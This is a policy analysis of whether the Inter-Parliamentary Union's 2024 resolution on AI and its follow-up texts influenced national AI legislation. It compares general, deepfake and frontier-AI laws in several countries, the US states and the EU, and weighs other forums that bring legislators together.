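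The drafters had access to people who worry about such risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, spoke at the first of three online workshops that the co-rapporteurs organised. The IPU's web page *Artificial intelligence* lists "potential extinction‑level events" among the risks of AI, and the IPU published a separate brief on extreme risks in 2026. The staff in Geneva are evidently willing to say more about these risks than the member parliaments did in the resolution they adopted.

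### How the draft changed

The legislators Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania began work on the resolution at the October 2023 Assembly in Luanda. In July 2024 they submitted a draft, *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (Rempel Garner and Lugangira, 2024). It had nine operative paragraphs and was shorter and more urgent than the final text.

| Subject | Draft of July 2024 | Adopted text |
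| --- | --- | --- |
| New laws | Parliaments should "quickly develop" them | Parliaments should "adopt or maintain" them |
| Existing laws | Parliaments should "urgently review" them | Parliaments should "give priority to reviewing" them |
| Risk | The aim is "preventing risk" | The aim is "mitigating risks to humanity" |
| AI's effects on democracy and human rights | The Assembly is "alarmed" | The Assembly is "noting" them |
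| National sovereignty | Not mentioned | Any initiative to regulate AI should recognise it |

The first change matters most for this question because a parliament that considers its existing framework strong can now comply by keeping it. That makes it very hard to tell whether a country that kept its framework was following the resolution.

The amendments also made parts of the resolution more specific. They added two paragraphs to the July draft, one on transparency, accountability and recourse and one on disclosure by companies. The text lost urgency but gained some content that legislators could use. The committee made nearly all of these changes. Its version, which the IPU circulated on 16 October, differs from the text adopted the next day only in small drafting details.

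The AI resolution's unanimity looks less impressive compared with a tougher resolution from the same year. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted the IPU's *Addressing the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapon systems* (2024), on weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. It urges parliaments to pass comprehensive laws, including a ban on weapons that work without human control. Thirteen delegations recorded opposition or reservations. India, Iran and Russia opposed the whole text, China and Lithuania had reservations about all of it, and Canada thought the paragraph on national laws was too prescriptive.

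Even in that paragraph, the IPU asks parliaments to legislate only "once international agreement has been reached" on what an autonomous weapon is. No such agreement existed when the Assembly voted, so a parliament that waited was following the IPU's recommendation.

### From resolution to declaration to motion

The IPU has followed up its AI resolution more actively than most. Its *Follow-up on implementation of the 2024 resolution* (2025) set out plans for a three-hour committee session in Tashkent that April, with about an hour each on what parliaments had done since October, international cooperation, and how parliaments use AI themselves. The paper says many parliaments had "intensified regulatory approaches" since the vote, but it doesn't name any.

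The IPU then organised a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025 with Malaysia's parliament, UNDP and the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association. More than 200 legislators and parliamentary staff from 65 countries agreed to the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025). In its press release, the IPU (2025) emphasised their call for global red lines, meaning limits that AI must never cross.

The declaration's introduction calls for governments, companies and others to agree quickly on red lines, but it does not propose any specific ones. None of the 13 recommendations to parliaments mentions red lines, so a parliament could carry out all 13 without taking a position on what AI should never do.

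Most of the declaration's recommendations are for parliaments to prepare to act, by assessing their readiness for AI, training members and staff, finding experts, holding inquiries, and creating bodies to oversee the technology. Only two deal directly with the content of legislation. One is for rules on AI in political life, which could be codes of conduct or, "where appropriate", regulation. The other is for parliaments to review areas such as data protection and identify where the law may need strengthening. The declaration builds on a resolution that called for strong legal frameworks, but does not recommend passing a general AI law.

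In April 2026 the IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted a motion, *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026). It asked parliaments to carry out the Kuala Lumpur recommendations in line with national priorities, name people to take part in exchanges, engage with international negotiations, and build expertise. It didn't repeat the call for red lines. The motion was the IPU's third text on AI in eighteen months, and it mainly asked parliaments to implement the previous one.

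A reasonable defence of this approach is that legislators who don't understand AI may write bad laws, and the IPU can help with training more easily than it can draft a statute for 184 parliaments. But its effect on national law by this route will be slow and indirect, and to detect it, somebody would have to follow particular legislators from the training to a later bill.

The declaration did include a useful timetable. Parliaments were to send progress updates by 1 June 2026, and the organisers were to publish a status report by 1 August. The IPU's AI page lists news from 20 July to 17 November 2026 and three recent publications, but no status report, though one may exist elsewhere. If none exists, the organisers missed the deadline for the one document that would have made the declaration easy to evaluate.

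There was other follow-up. In January 2025 the Bundestag published its delegation's usual report on the October 2024 Assembly, *149. Versammlung der Interparlamentarischen Union* (2025). The Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, which had helped organise the Kuala Lumpur conference, reports that parliamentary events during a week of AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026 built on the Kuala Lumpur Declaration (CPA, 2026).

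The IPU's *Parliamentary oversight of AI* (2026) describes a May 2026 webinar where South African and Irish legislators presented their work. Both were responding mainly to events at home or in Europe. In South Africa, a presidential commission gave the discussion momentum in 2022. The government released a draft AI policy in early 2026 but withdrew it after public comments, some of which pointed out that AI had written parts of it. Ireland has a parliamentary committee devoted to AI. To apply the EU's AI Act, the country is also setting up an AI office and giving powers to 15 existing regulators.

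Kenya is a more promising place to look for influence. The Parliament of Kenya has a report from its delegation to Kuala Lumpur that includes the declaration and the delegation's recommendations. In February 2026, three months after the conference, the Kenyan Senate began debating an AI bill that would create a regulator and classify systems by risk. The declaration therefore had a documented route into parliament shortly before the bill. However, Kenya's National Assembly had already called for a regulatory framework in June 2025. Researchers would need to find out when the Senate's drafters started work and whether any of them had read the report.

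### What "more than 60 parliaments" have done

The April 2026 motion says that more than 60 parliaments have taken "significant action on AI". The number appears to come from *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), a web page that the IPU updates monthly and that listed 68 countries in May 2026. The page says only that the IPU has observed "parliamentary actions" in those countries, and these include reports, working groups and policy discussions. For its event *Parliamentary oversight of AI* that same month, the IPU described the actions as ranging from legislative reviews to training programmes for members and staff.

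Many of the entries are modest. The entry for Burkina Faso lists a question to the government, a minister's reply and a forthcoming bill on digital technology. Senegal's describes a cross-party network. New Zealand's covers a bill on deepfakes and a parliamentary friendship group's discussion with an American expert. Switzerland's includes two motions and an exhibition on art and AI at a parliamentary open day.

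Sorting the 68 entries by the strongest action in each gives a better idea of how much law there is.

| Strongest action in the IPU's entry, May 2026 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| A general AI law | 7 (El Salvador, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Peru, South Korea, Vietnam) |
| A narrower law that deals with AI | 13 |
| No enacted AI law: bills, motions, inquiries, committees or discussions | 48 |

Just over a quarter of the countries had enacted a law that deals with AI, and about a tenth had a general AI law. The count of 20 laws excludes Algeria's 2024 cybercrime amendment, a borderline case because its entry refers to advanced technologies in general.

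Some of the 20 countries had legislated before the resolution. Peru passed its general law in July 2023, and Austria and Russia passed narrower ones in the first seven months of 2024. The dates listed for Greece, Singapore and Sri Lanka don't show whether their laws came before or after the vote. The other 14 countries each have at least one law that clearly came after it.

The figures look worse than they should for two reasons. Nineteen of the 68 countries are in the European Union, where the AI Act applies directly and national parliaments have less reason to pass a general law of their own. Some entries are also out of date. Canada's entry still lists a government bill as under discussion, although the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Other entries may have missed bills that became law.

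The IPU's count rose from 37 parliaments in June 2025 (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments*, 2025) to 57 around the time of the Kuala Lumpur conference (BGIPU) and 67 in April 2026. Part of this growth comes from better record-keeping. At the June 2025 meeting, the moderator asked legislators whose parliaments were missing from the list to speak to an IPU official so that he could add them. The IPU compiled its first data four months after the resolution, so there is no earlier count to show whether parliaments became more active because of it.

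The list also includes the United States, although Congress left the IPU decades ago. Including it makes sense if the list is meant to record what parliaments are doing about AI, but it also means that the total doesn't measure how many parliaments followed an IPU resolution.

UNDP used more cautious language in October 2026. It says its guidance note *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence*, based on evidence that it and its partners gathered, describes parliaments' priorities, the support they need, and how they are "beginning to take action". That phrase fits the 68 entries better than "significant action" does.

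### Laws against deepfakes

Deepfakes are the most common subject of the narrower laws. Eight of the 13 countries passed laws on deepfakes or other manipulated content: Chile, Colombia, Cyprus, Latvia, Malaysia, Singapore, Sri Lanka and the United States. Several other parliaments have bills on the subject. This legislation matches one of the resolution's clearest requests, so if the resolution influenced any legislation, it was most likely this.

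But the laws address different problems. Latvia's first law, from May 2024, punishes deepfakes meant to influence elections, and Singapore's law protects people from deepfakes during election periods. Colombia increased penalties for identity fraud. The resolution was specifically concerned with intimate images, which the American Take It Down Act of May 2025 and a Latvian amendment of March 2026 both cover.

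The American law is a useful comparison because Congress had no delegation in Geneva, yet it acted on the same problem within seven months of the resolution. This is only one country, and the resolution might still have helped a bill elsewhere. Even so, the new laws are what one would expect if cheap image generators had created the same scandal in many countries at once.

### Three actions that the IPU links to its resolutions

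The IPU's report on its 2025 survey, *Informes de los Parlamentos Miembros de la UIP sobre las medidas adoptadas* (2025), gives three examples that concern AI or technology. The IPU does not credit its October 2024 resolution with an AI law in any of them.

The first is a Swiss parliamentary request of December 2024. The IPU calls it a motion and says the lower house asked the government for a national strategy on AI and autonomous weapons, reflecting concerns from the March 2024 resolution on weapons. *KI-Strategie für die Sicherheit und Verteidigung der Schweiz* (Antoine Lévêque, 2025) describes it as a postulate, which in Switzerland only obliges the government to look into a subject and report back, whereas a motion can require it to propose a law. The government supported the postulate, and the house adopted it without a vote.

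The resolution could have influenced the proposal, which the house's security committee announced seven months later, in October 2024. But Lévêque's summary doesn't mention the IPU. According to the summary, the committee also wanted to know how the army could use these technologies and what opportunities they offered Swiss arms manufacturers, which were not the IPU's main concerns. A committee member who had attended the Geneva Assembly could have suggested the idea, and the committee's minutes might show whether the resolution played a part. At most, it helped produce a request for a report.

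The timing is a bigger problem for Thailand's example. Its parliament set up a subcommittee on AI governance in early 2024 to oversee the country's AI ethics guidelines. The IPU says the subcommittee's mandate was closely linked to concerns in the IPU's resolutions on AI and autonomous weapons. The AI resolution came more than half a year after the subcommittee was set up, so it cannot have been the cause. The weapons resolution dates from 27 March 2024, which was probably also after the subcommittee was set up.

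The subcommittee's stated job was to monitor Thai guidelines that already existed, which is a sufficient reason for creating it. The strongest argument for the Thai claim is that the IPU's work began before the vote. Rempel Garner and Lugangira held their workshops between January and March 2024, and a Thai legislator might have attended one, though the IPU doesn't say so.

Of the three examples, only Vietnam's is a law. In June 2025 its National Assembly passed a law on science, technology and innovation, and told the IPU that the law incorporates principles from the Geneva Declaration. The Declaration is separate from the AI resolution, but both came out of the same IPU Assembly in October 2024.

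That is better evidence than the IPU has for most of its examples, but the entry doesn't identify a clause that came from the declaration. A more obvious cause is that in December 2024 the Politburo of Vietnam's Communist Party, which sets the country's policy, issued its own resolution demanding breakthroughs in science, technology and innovation. A one-party legislature would have acted on that resolution regardless of the IPU.

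In the same month, Vietnam passed a law on the digital technology industry that includes rules on managing the risks of AI systems. The law would have been a natural example of follow-up to the AI resolution, and Vietnam was already reporting to the IPU on two other laws. But the IPU's examples of follow-up include neither this law nor South Korea's AI law, although South Korea also answered the survey.

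### Five AI laws compared

If the resolution had shaped the new general AI laws, they should contain its recommendations, especially those that other international texts don't make. The European Union's AI Act is the obvious alternative source for these laws. It entered into force in August 2024, two months before the IPU vote, and regulates AI systems by how risky their uses are.

The table compares five national laws with the EU Act and the resolution on five provisions. Both texts contain the first provision, two others are typical of the EU Act, and the remaining two fit the resolution better. The comparison is rough because it relies on the IPU's short summaries and the widely reported main features of each law, not on a clause-by-clause analysis.

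| Provision | IPU resolution | EU AI Act | South Korea (December 2024) | Japan (May 2025) | Italy (September 2025) | Kazakhstan (November 2025) | Vietnam (December 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling people about AI use or AI-made content | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Yes | No binding duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heavier duties for riskier systems | Mentioned in the preamble only | Yes | Yes | No | Through the EU Act | Yes | Yes |
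| A list of banned practices | No | Yes | No | No | Through the EU Act | Yes | Yes |
| State promotion of AI research and development | Yes | Partly, through supervised testing schemes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recourse for people whose rights AI has violated | Yes | Partly, through complaints to regulators | Not in the IPU's summary | Not in the IPU's summary | Not in the IPU's summary | Not in the IPU's summary | Not in the IPU's summary |

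**Italy** has to follow the EU Act, and its own law adds national rules and gives the government powers to apply the Act. The law resembles the Act because the Act is binding, so the resemblance is not evidence for or against voluntary copying.

**Kazakhstan and Vietnam** have the AI laws closest to the EU Act among the countries that don't have to follow it. Both laws sort systems by risk and ban some practices. The IPA CIS model law is another possible source for Kazakhstan's law.

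**South Korea** has a version of the EU's high-risk category, called "high-impact" AI, but no list of banned practices. It also sets safety requirements for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. The EU has similar rules for the most capable general-purpose models, but the IPU resolution has none.

**Japan's** law does not closely resemble either text. It directs the government to promote AI and draw up a national strategy. The government can investigate misuse, name the companies responsible and recommend corrections, but the law includes no fines.

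All five laws promote AI research, as the resolution recommends, but each government wants an AI industry and so had reason to do this without the IPU. Recourse for victims would be stronger evidence of the resolution's influence because it is the most distinctive provision the resolution recommends for an AI law. The IPU's summaries of the five laws don't mention it. The full statutes may well include some form of it, so its absence from the summaries is only weak evidence against the resolution's influence.

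The timing also offers little evidence that the resolution influenced these laws. South Korea's legislators merged 19 bills into one law ten weeks after the Geneva vote in October 2024, so much of the work must have been done before the vote. Italy's government approved its bill in April 2024, a Japanese government study group started work that summer, and Kazakh deputies began drafting in 2024. Vietnam's law is probably the only one of the five whose drafters started after the vote.

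### Are the laws becoming more alike?

At the start of 2024 none of these five countries had a general AI law, and two years later all of them did. This would count as convergence in the study of forty environmental policies.

The first four rows of the table allow a crude version of their comparison between pairs of countries. Pairs of the five countries share an average of 2.5 of the four provisions. South Korea, Italy, Kazakhstan and Vietnam share an average of 3.5 with one another, while Japan shares only the promotion of research with each of them. Five countries and four broad provisions are far too few for a general conclusion, but the pattern looks more like a group forming around the EU's approach than like every country moving towards the same law.

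El Salvador would widen the split. Its February 2025 law creates a national AI agency and exempts pilot tests from some liability, and the IPU says it aims to encourage research and development. Four months earlier, the IPU's resolution had called for laws that "affirm the accountability" of those who use AI.

Laws with similar headings can also contain very different rules. South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, while the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice. Countries' environmental laws likewise agreed much more on what to regulate than on exact limits. The IPU told delegates in 2025 that regulatory approaches "diverge regionally". The *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds some common patterns but no standard approach to AI regulation.

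### The EU's law as a template

When the IPU's list of parliamentary actions names a foreign model for a bill, that model is usually the EU AI Act. The IPU says the Act has influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye and inspired Brazil's main AI bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024. No entry credits the IPU's own resolution with a law or a bill. The IPU has strong reason to record such a case, so the lack of one is fairly strong evidence that it didn't know of any by May 2026.

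Scholars call the spread of EU rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". For AI, the evidence here consists of observations about individual bills, most of which have not become law. A proper study would compare the wording of successive drafts and check whether countries that trade heavily with the EU copied more of the AI Act than similar countries that don't. Until someone does that, we can reasonably say that many drafters have used the Act as a reference, but not how much it changed their bills.

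A detailed law is more useful to drafters than a two-page list of principles, because it has definitions, categories and penalties that they can simplify. A request to keep legal frameworks strong gives them much less to work with. At the June 2025 meeting that Digital Watch reported, a member of Bahrain's upper house said the chamber had used the EU Act as a benchmark and made its own version simpler. The chamber had approved that bill in April 2024, before the EU Act was in force.

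The EU Act may also explain some of what the resolution and national laws have in common. A European Commission expert on AI policy spoke at the co-rapporteurs' third workshop on 6 March 2024, a week before the European Parliament approved the Act. The resolution's preamble later acknowledged initiatives that favour a "risk-based approach". A national law that uses this approach could have taken it from the EU, as the IPU's drafters may have done.

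Copying a law before it has been tested carries risks. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. South Korea borrowed the idea of a high-risk category, and its law took effect in January 2026, so the category is in operation there before it is in the EU.

Rodrigo Goñi Romero, who chaired the Committee of the Future in Uruguay's parliament, told the IPU's June 2025 meeting that his country preferred a general legal framework and would see how larger jurisdictions fared before writing detailed rules. Axel Voss, one of the European Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, sat on the same panel. If Uruguay eventually adopts rules like the EU's, that contact may be part of the reason, even if no Uruguayan legislator cites the resolution.

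## Whether the record carries over to frontier AI

Most of the AI laws that followed the 2024 resolution cover AI in general, from chatbots to hiring software. An AI safety forum would have a narrower subject, the severe risks of models that a few companies build. That difference affects which countries need to act, how fast, and who within each government can act. The IPU's record on other subjects could therefore make such a forum look more or less promising than it is.

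### What the IPU now does about extreme risks

The IPU says its staff's 2026 issue brief on extreme risks, *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, offers legislators practical steps towards democratic accountability, international cooperation and public safety. On 29 September 2026 the IPU also published an op-ed, *AI urgently requires democratic leadership*. Neither text is a resolution, so neither creates even the weak duties that a resolution does. The staff have some authority for this work, because a committee motion from the IPU (2026) describes the 2024 resolution as a "comprehensive mandate" to act on all aspects of AI governance.

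The IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, the announcement of a webinar for legislators, names four dangers:

- AI that can carry out cyberattacks, including against the systems that control nuclear weapons;
- AI that helps non-experts develop biological or chemical weapons;
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy;
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The IPU argues that parliaments should be involved because somebody has to decide how much risk a society will accept. Scientists might estimate that releasing a model creates a one in 10,000 chance of a deadly epidemic, but they have no special authority to say whether that is tolerable. This is a good reason for legislators to set the limit, but it doesn't show that legislators in a country with no frontier developer could enforce one.

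The same announcement promotes the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal to ban certain AI capabilities and uses outright. Scientists, former heads of government and campaign groups launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. Governments have not reached one, and less than a month remains. The idea still has prominent supporters, including Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. In September 2026 he told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, and called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

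A red line needs a lot of drafting before it can become law. The rule "No AI system may help people make biological weapons" doesn't define how much help is too much, and any system that teaches chemistry well helps a little. A statute would have to specify which test shows that a model has crossed the line, who runs the test, and what the developer must do next. An IPU resolution is too short to settle these details.

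The IPU can evidently attract an American legislator even though Congress is not a member, which is encouraging. The webinar's listed speakers include Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who co-sponsored a bill on advanced AI called the FRONTIER Act, and Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, but no Chinese legislator. Trahan and Benifei had both worked on AI legislation before the IPU listed them, so a later law from either would be weak evidence of the webinar's influence.

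### Few countries build frontier models

Almost all frontier developers are American or Chinese. France has Mistral, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If these four countries required safety tests before release, the rules would cover nearly every frontier model, even if the more than 180 other parliaments did nothing. Quotas for women are harder in this sense because each country has to adopt its own.

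But a forum that needs only a few countries cannot make up for losing one of them. The United States is what Finnemore and Sikkink call a critical state for this norm, and Congress does not belong to the IPU. Even if Congress rejoined, the IPU would still exclude the American legislatures that have passed laws on frontier developers, those of California, New York and Illinois, because it admits only the parliaments of sovereign states.

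There is also an argument that many countries need to legislate. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) contrasts nuclear weapons, which relatively few actors control, with AI, which spreads rapidly and affects many fields at once. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can run copies in countries where the developer's government has no authority. Those countries may need laws on the criminal use of AI, on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and on protecting hospitals and power grids.

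How much each group of laws matters depends partly on how AI will develop, which is disputed. As FAS explains, people who see AI as a normal technology might expect defensive systems to spread over a couple of decades and keep the danger manageable. On that view, a large assembly has time to work, and all its members have something useful to do. People who expect superintelligence might want drastic regulation soon. They should care mainly about the few countries where the developers are, and an assembly of 184 parliaments is a poor way to reach those countries.

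Laws in some places without a leading developer could still affect American and Chinese developers. The European Union can fine a developer that sells there, wherever it is based. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. Taiwan's parliament isn't in the IPU either, though.

### Models change faster than resolutions

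The IPU began work on its AI resolution two and a half years before it asked parliaments, in April 2026, to carry out the recommendations that followed from it. In September 2024, after the co-rapporteurs had submitted their draft, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. That approach soon became standard among leading developers.

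In the outcome document of the Kuala Lumpur conference, the IPU and its partners expressed deep concern about the "widening gap" between the speed of AI development and institutions' ability to keep up.

The delay matters less than it seems, however, because national legislation is slow too. California's first frontier AI bill appeared in February 2024, and the state's first frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. If an assembly adopted a good text within a year, getting it through parliaments would still be the slowest step. A recommendation can also stay useful for years if it allows for change. For example, a forum could ask parliaments to give a regulator the power to update the definition of a frontier model every year, without trying to define one itself. That would last longer than a list of the capabilities that worried delegates at the time.

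Carrying out such a recommendation requires a competent regulator and legislators who can supervise it. The IPU (2026) reports that speakers at a series of AI meetings in Geneva in July 2026 warned that many parliaments, especially in poorer countries, need better technical advice and research support. An assembly that provided that advice and support might achieve more than one that spent its time amending texts.

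### Governments have the strongest powers

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and a new "voluntary" framework gives officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

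An assembly of legislators could have done none of this. The models were unavailable for 19 days, and the episode fell between the IPU's April and October Assemblies. Kissling attributes the early IPU's influence to its access to governments, and such access would matter even more for frontier AI.

But legislatures decide what powers governments have. Congress passed the current export control statute in 2018, and could restrict how the Commerce Department uses it or replace the voluntary framework with a licensing law. Legislators can also demand information. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework. Members of Congress could ask what the tests measure and what happens to a model that fails, and colleagues abroad could then ask their own governments whether they had seen the results. The IPU said in an earlier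 op-ed that parliaments should hold governments to the commitments they make at AI summits, which is a realistic task for an assembly with no power to regulate.

Britain shows that awareness can achieve little when the government does not bring a bill. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of both houses, was still asking for an AI bill and a single regulator with power to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said no country had an approach that was "fit for purpose". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, he also told Parliament that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control.

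Britain belongs to the IPU, and its legislators have already made much stronger arguments on the record than those in the 2024 resolution. They would learn little from another resolution. It might help more in a parliament where nobody has raised the subject, but few such parliaments are in countries with frontier developers.

### When shared danger is enough

Governments may put off regulating AI because they expect regulation to let a rival get ahead. Some people think the danger is large enough to bring rivals together. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, point out that countries have governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. A candidate for UN Secretary-General has called for AI regulation similar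 to that of nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

A simple model shows when a non-binding recommendation could help. Suppose two rival countries each decide whether to make developers test AI models for three months before release. If only one requires tests, it loses 5 points from falling behind and the other gains 2 from moving ahead. Testing also reduces the danger to both countries, and each country's tests reduce it by the same amount. The result depends on the size of that reduction.

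| Danger removed when one country tests | Best choice if the rival tests | Best choice if the rival doesn't | Use of a non-binding recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | Don't test | Don't test | Little. Both would be better off if both tested, but each gains by breaking its word. |
| 3 points | Test | Don't test | Considerable, if it convinces each country that the other will test. |
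| 6 points | Test | Test | Little, unless a government has underestimated the danger. |

Optimists about shared danger can be right only if the second or third row of the table is true and governments believe it. Rough (2026), in *AI safety*, a briefing for British legislators, notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. Two governments facing the same danger could therefore act as if they were in different rows. Legislators could move a government down the table by holding hearings and questioning scientists in public.

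In the middle row, each country also has to find out whether the other is really testing. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the precedent Üzümcü knows best, inspectors visit member countries, which must also write its prohibitions into their criminal law. A forum of legislators could offer assurances but no inspections, so its members would have to rely on published test results or a separate agreement between governments.

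Recent contact between the United States and China suggests that neither government considers the danger trivial. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were necessary. The US Treasury Secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

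The two executives took these early steps without an assembly, but legislators could still make it harder for either side to abandon them quietly. Koenig-Archibugi and Bareis found that contact between legislators tends to bring their countries' foreign policies closer, which would help here. But Chinese legislators are unlikely to take a position that the Communist Party has not approved.

### Three American states and one set of ideas

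The three state laws are a test of whether laws on frontier AI can converge without an international assembly. California's SB 53, the first of them, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. The table compares SB 53 and the RAISE Act with the EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

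| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and over $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | The same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, with no revenue threshold |
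| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days |
| Independent audits | Not required, but developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Not required | The voluntary code expects outside evaluation in many cases |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

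Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law takes effect in January 2027, at the same time as New York's, and the audits begin in 2028.

The laws agree most closely on which companies they cover and on the duty to publish a framework. They differ more on deadlines and audits. European fines can also be much larger than American ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in the EU, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York. A developer might treat the American fine as a minor expense, though bad publicity could cost it much more.

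### Who copied whom

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is useful for tracing influence because it is arbitrary. President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023 to decide which developers had to report to the federal government. Four months later, the California senator Scott Wiener put the same number in SB 1047, a bill that also required annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener used it to develop SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

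New York's legislature had passed its own bill in June 2025, before California acted. It had the same computing threshold and 72-hour deadline as SB 1047, and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The maximum fine for a first violation fell to $1 million, the same as California's, but New York kept its 72-hour deadline. Hochul said the law built on California's framework and created a "unified benchmark".

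The New York amendments pass three of the four attribution tests. They came after SB 53, their content matches it, and the governor named it as the source. New York would probably have had a frontier AI law anyway, so California's effect was on the law's content. Holzinger and colleagues found that communication between governments had no clear effect on exact policy settings, but New York adopted California's thresholds and fine, probably because the same companies operate in both states and had lobbied for uniform rules. President Trump had also signed an order that month directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave states a reason to avoid being accused of having conflicting rules.

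One shared passage does come from an international recommendation. SB 53 defines an AI model as a system that infers from its input "how to generate outputs" that can influence "physical or virtual environments". The OECD used these phrases in its November 2023 definition of an AI system, and the EU's AI Act has nearly the same definition. A drafter could copy the OECD's definition into a bill, unlike the calls for strong frameworks in the IPU's resolution. Governments and their experts wrote the definition, so it is stronger evidence for usable soft law than for an assembly of legislators.

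American states are also an unusually easy case for convergence. They share a language, have similar legal systems, and deal with many of the same companies and campaigners. The National Conference of State Legislatures has also brought their legislators together since 1975, and James Maroney, a state senator from Connecticut, helped lead a working group on AI with members from dozens of states. The comparison therefore shows that laws can converge without a resolution, but not that they can converge without contact between legislators. Researchers could ask the sponsors in New York and Illinois how they first got the Californian text.

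Copying the threshold has also spread a possible weakness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The threshold may therefore miss some of the models legislators wanted to cover. Under SB 53, a state agency is to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but the legislature would still have to pass them. A forum that recommended one number worldwide would make such a mistake harder to correct.

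### Other ways to bring legislators together

The OECD runs a Global Parliamentary Network, which includes a group on AI and gives legislators direct access to the organisation's analysts. The group could help legislators turn the OECD's definitions and incident data into bills, which is close to what the conditional view recommends. The United States is an OECD member but China is not, which is an obvious weakness. The network also doesn't adopt texts that national delegations must take back to their parliaments, although the IPU's experience suggests that this is a small loss.

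Some campaign groups approach legislators one at a time. In ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, a campaigner writes that some legislators suspect technology executives of exaggerating the danger to attract investment. The campaigner replies that scientists with no such interest give the same warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely. At a meeting in Brussels in February 2026, legislators heard about mass unemployment and autonomous weapons, and around 100 protesters demonstrated outside afterwards (PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*).

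Campaigners who brief legislators directly can concentrate on the few parliaments that matter most and propose a specific bill without asking 184 delegations to agree to it. But the legislators hear from an organisation that has already decided what the law should be. A briefing in London also does nothing to reassure a legislator in Washington that Britain will act, because that requires legislators from the two countries to meet.

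AI Safety Connect holds meetings on AI safety alongside summits and UN sessions. Its co-founder Nicolas Miailhe was among the listed speakers at the IPU's webinar. It can bring legislators together with developers and government officials, which an ordinary IPU committee rarely does. But it is better suited to starting a forum than to serving as one, because it has no members with a duty to report back to their parliaments, and any effect on legislation would depend on what individual guests chose to do.

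UN member states created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting, in 2025, and it first met in Geneva in July 2026. The IPU's briefing for legislators, *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), predicted that the frameworks and standards emerging from that week's meetings would "set the terms" for national AI laws. That seems too strong, because the Dialogue's main product is a summary by its co-chairs and it doesn't cover military AI. In September 2025, a senior White House official also told the UN that the United States rejected centralised global governance of AI.

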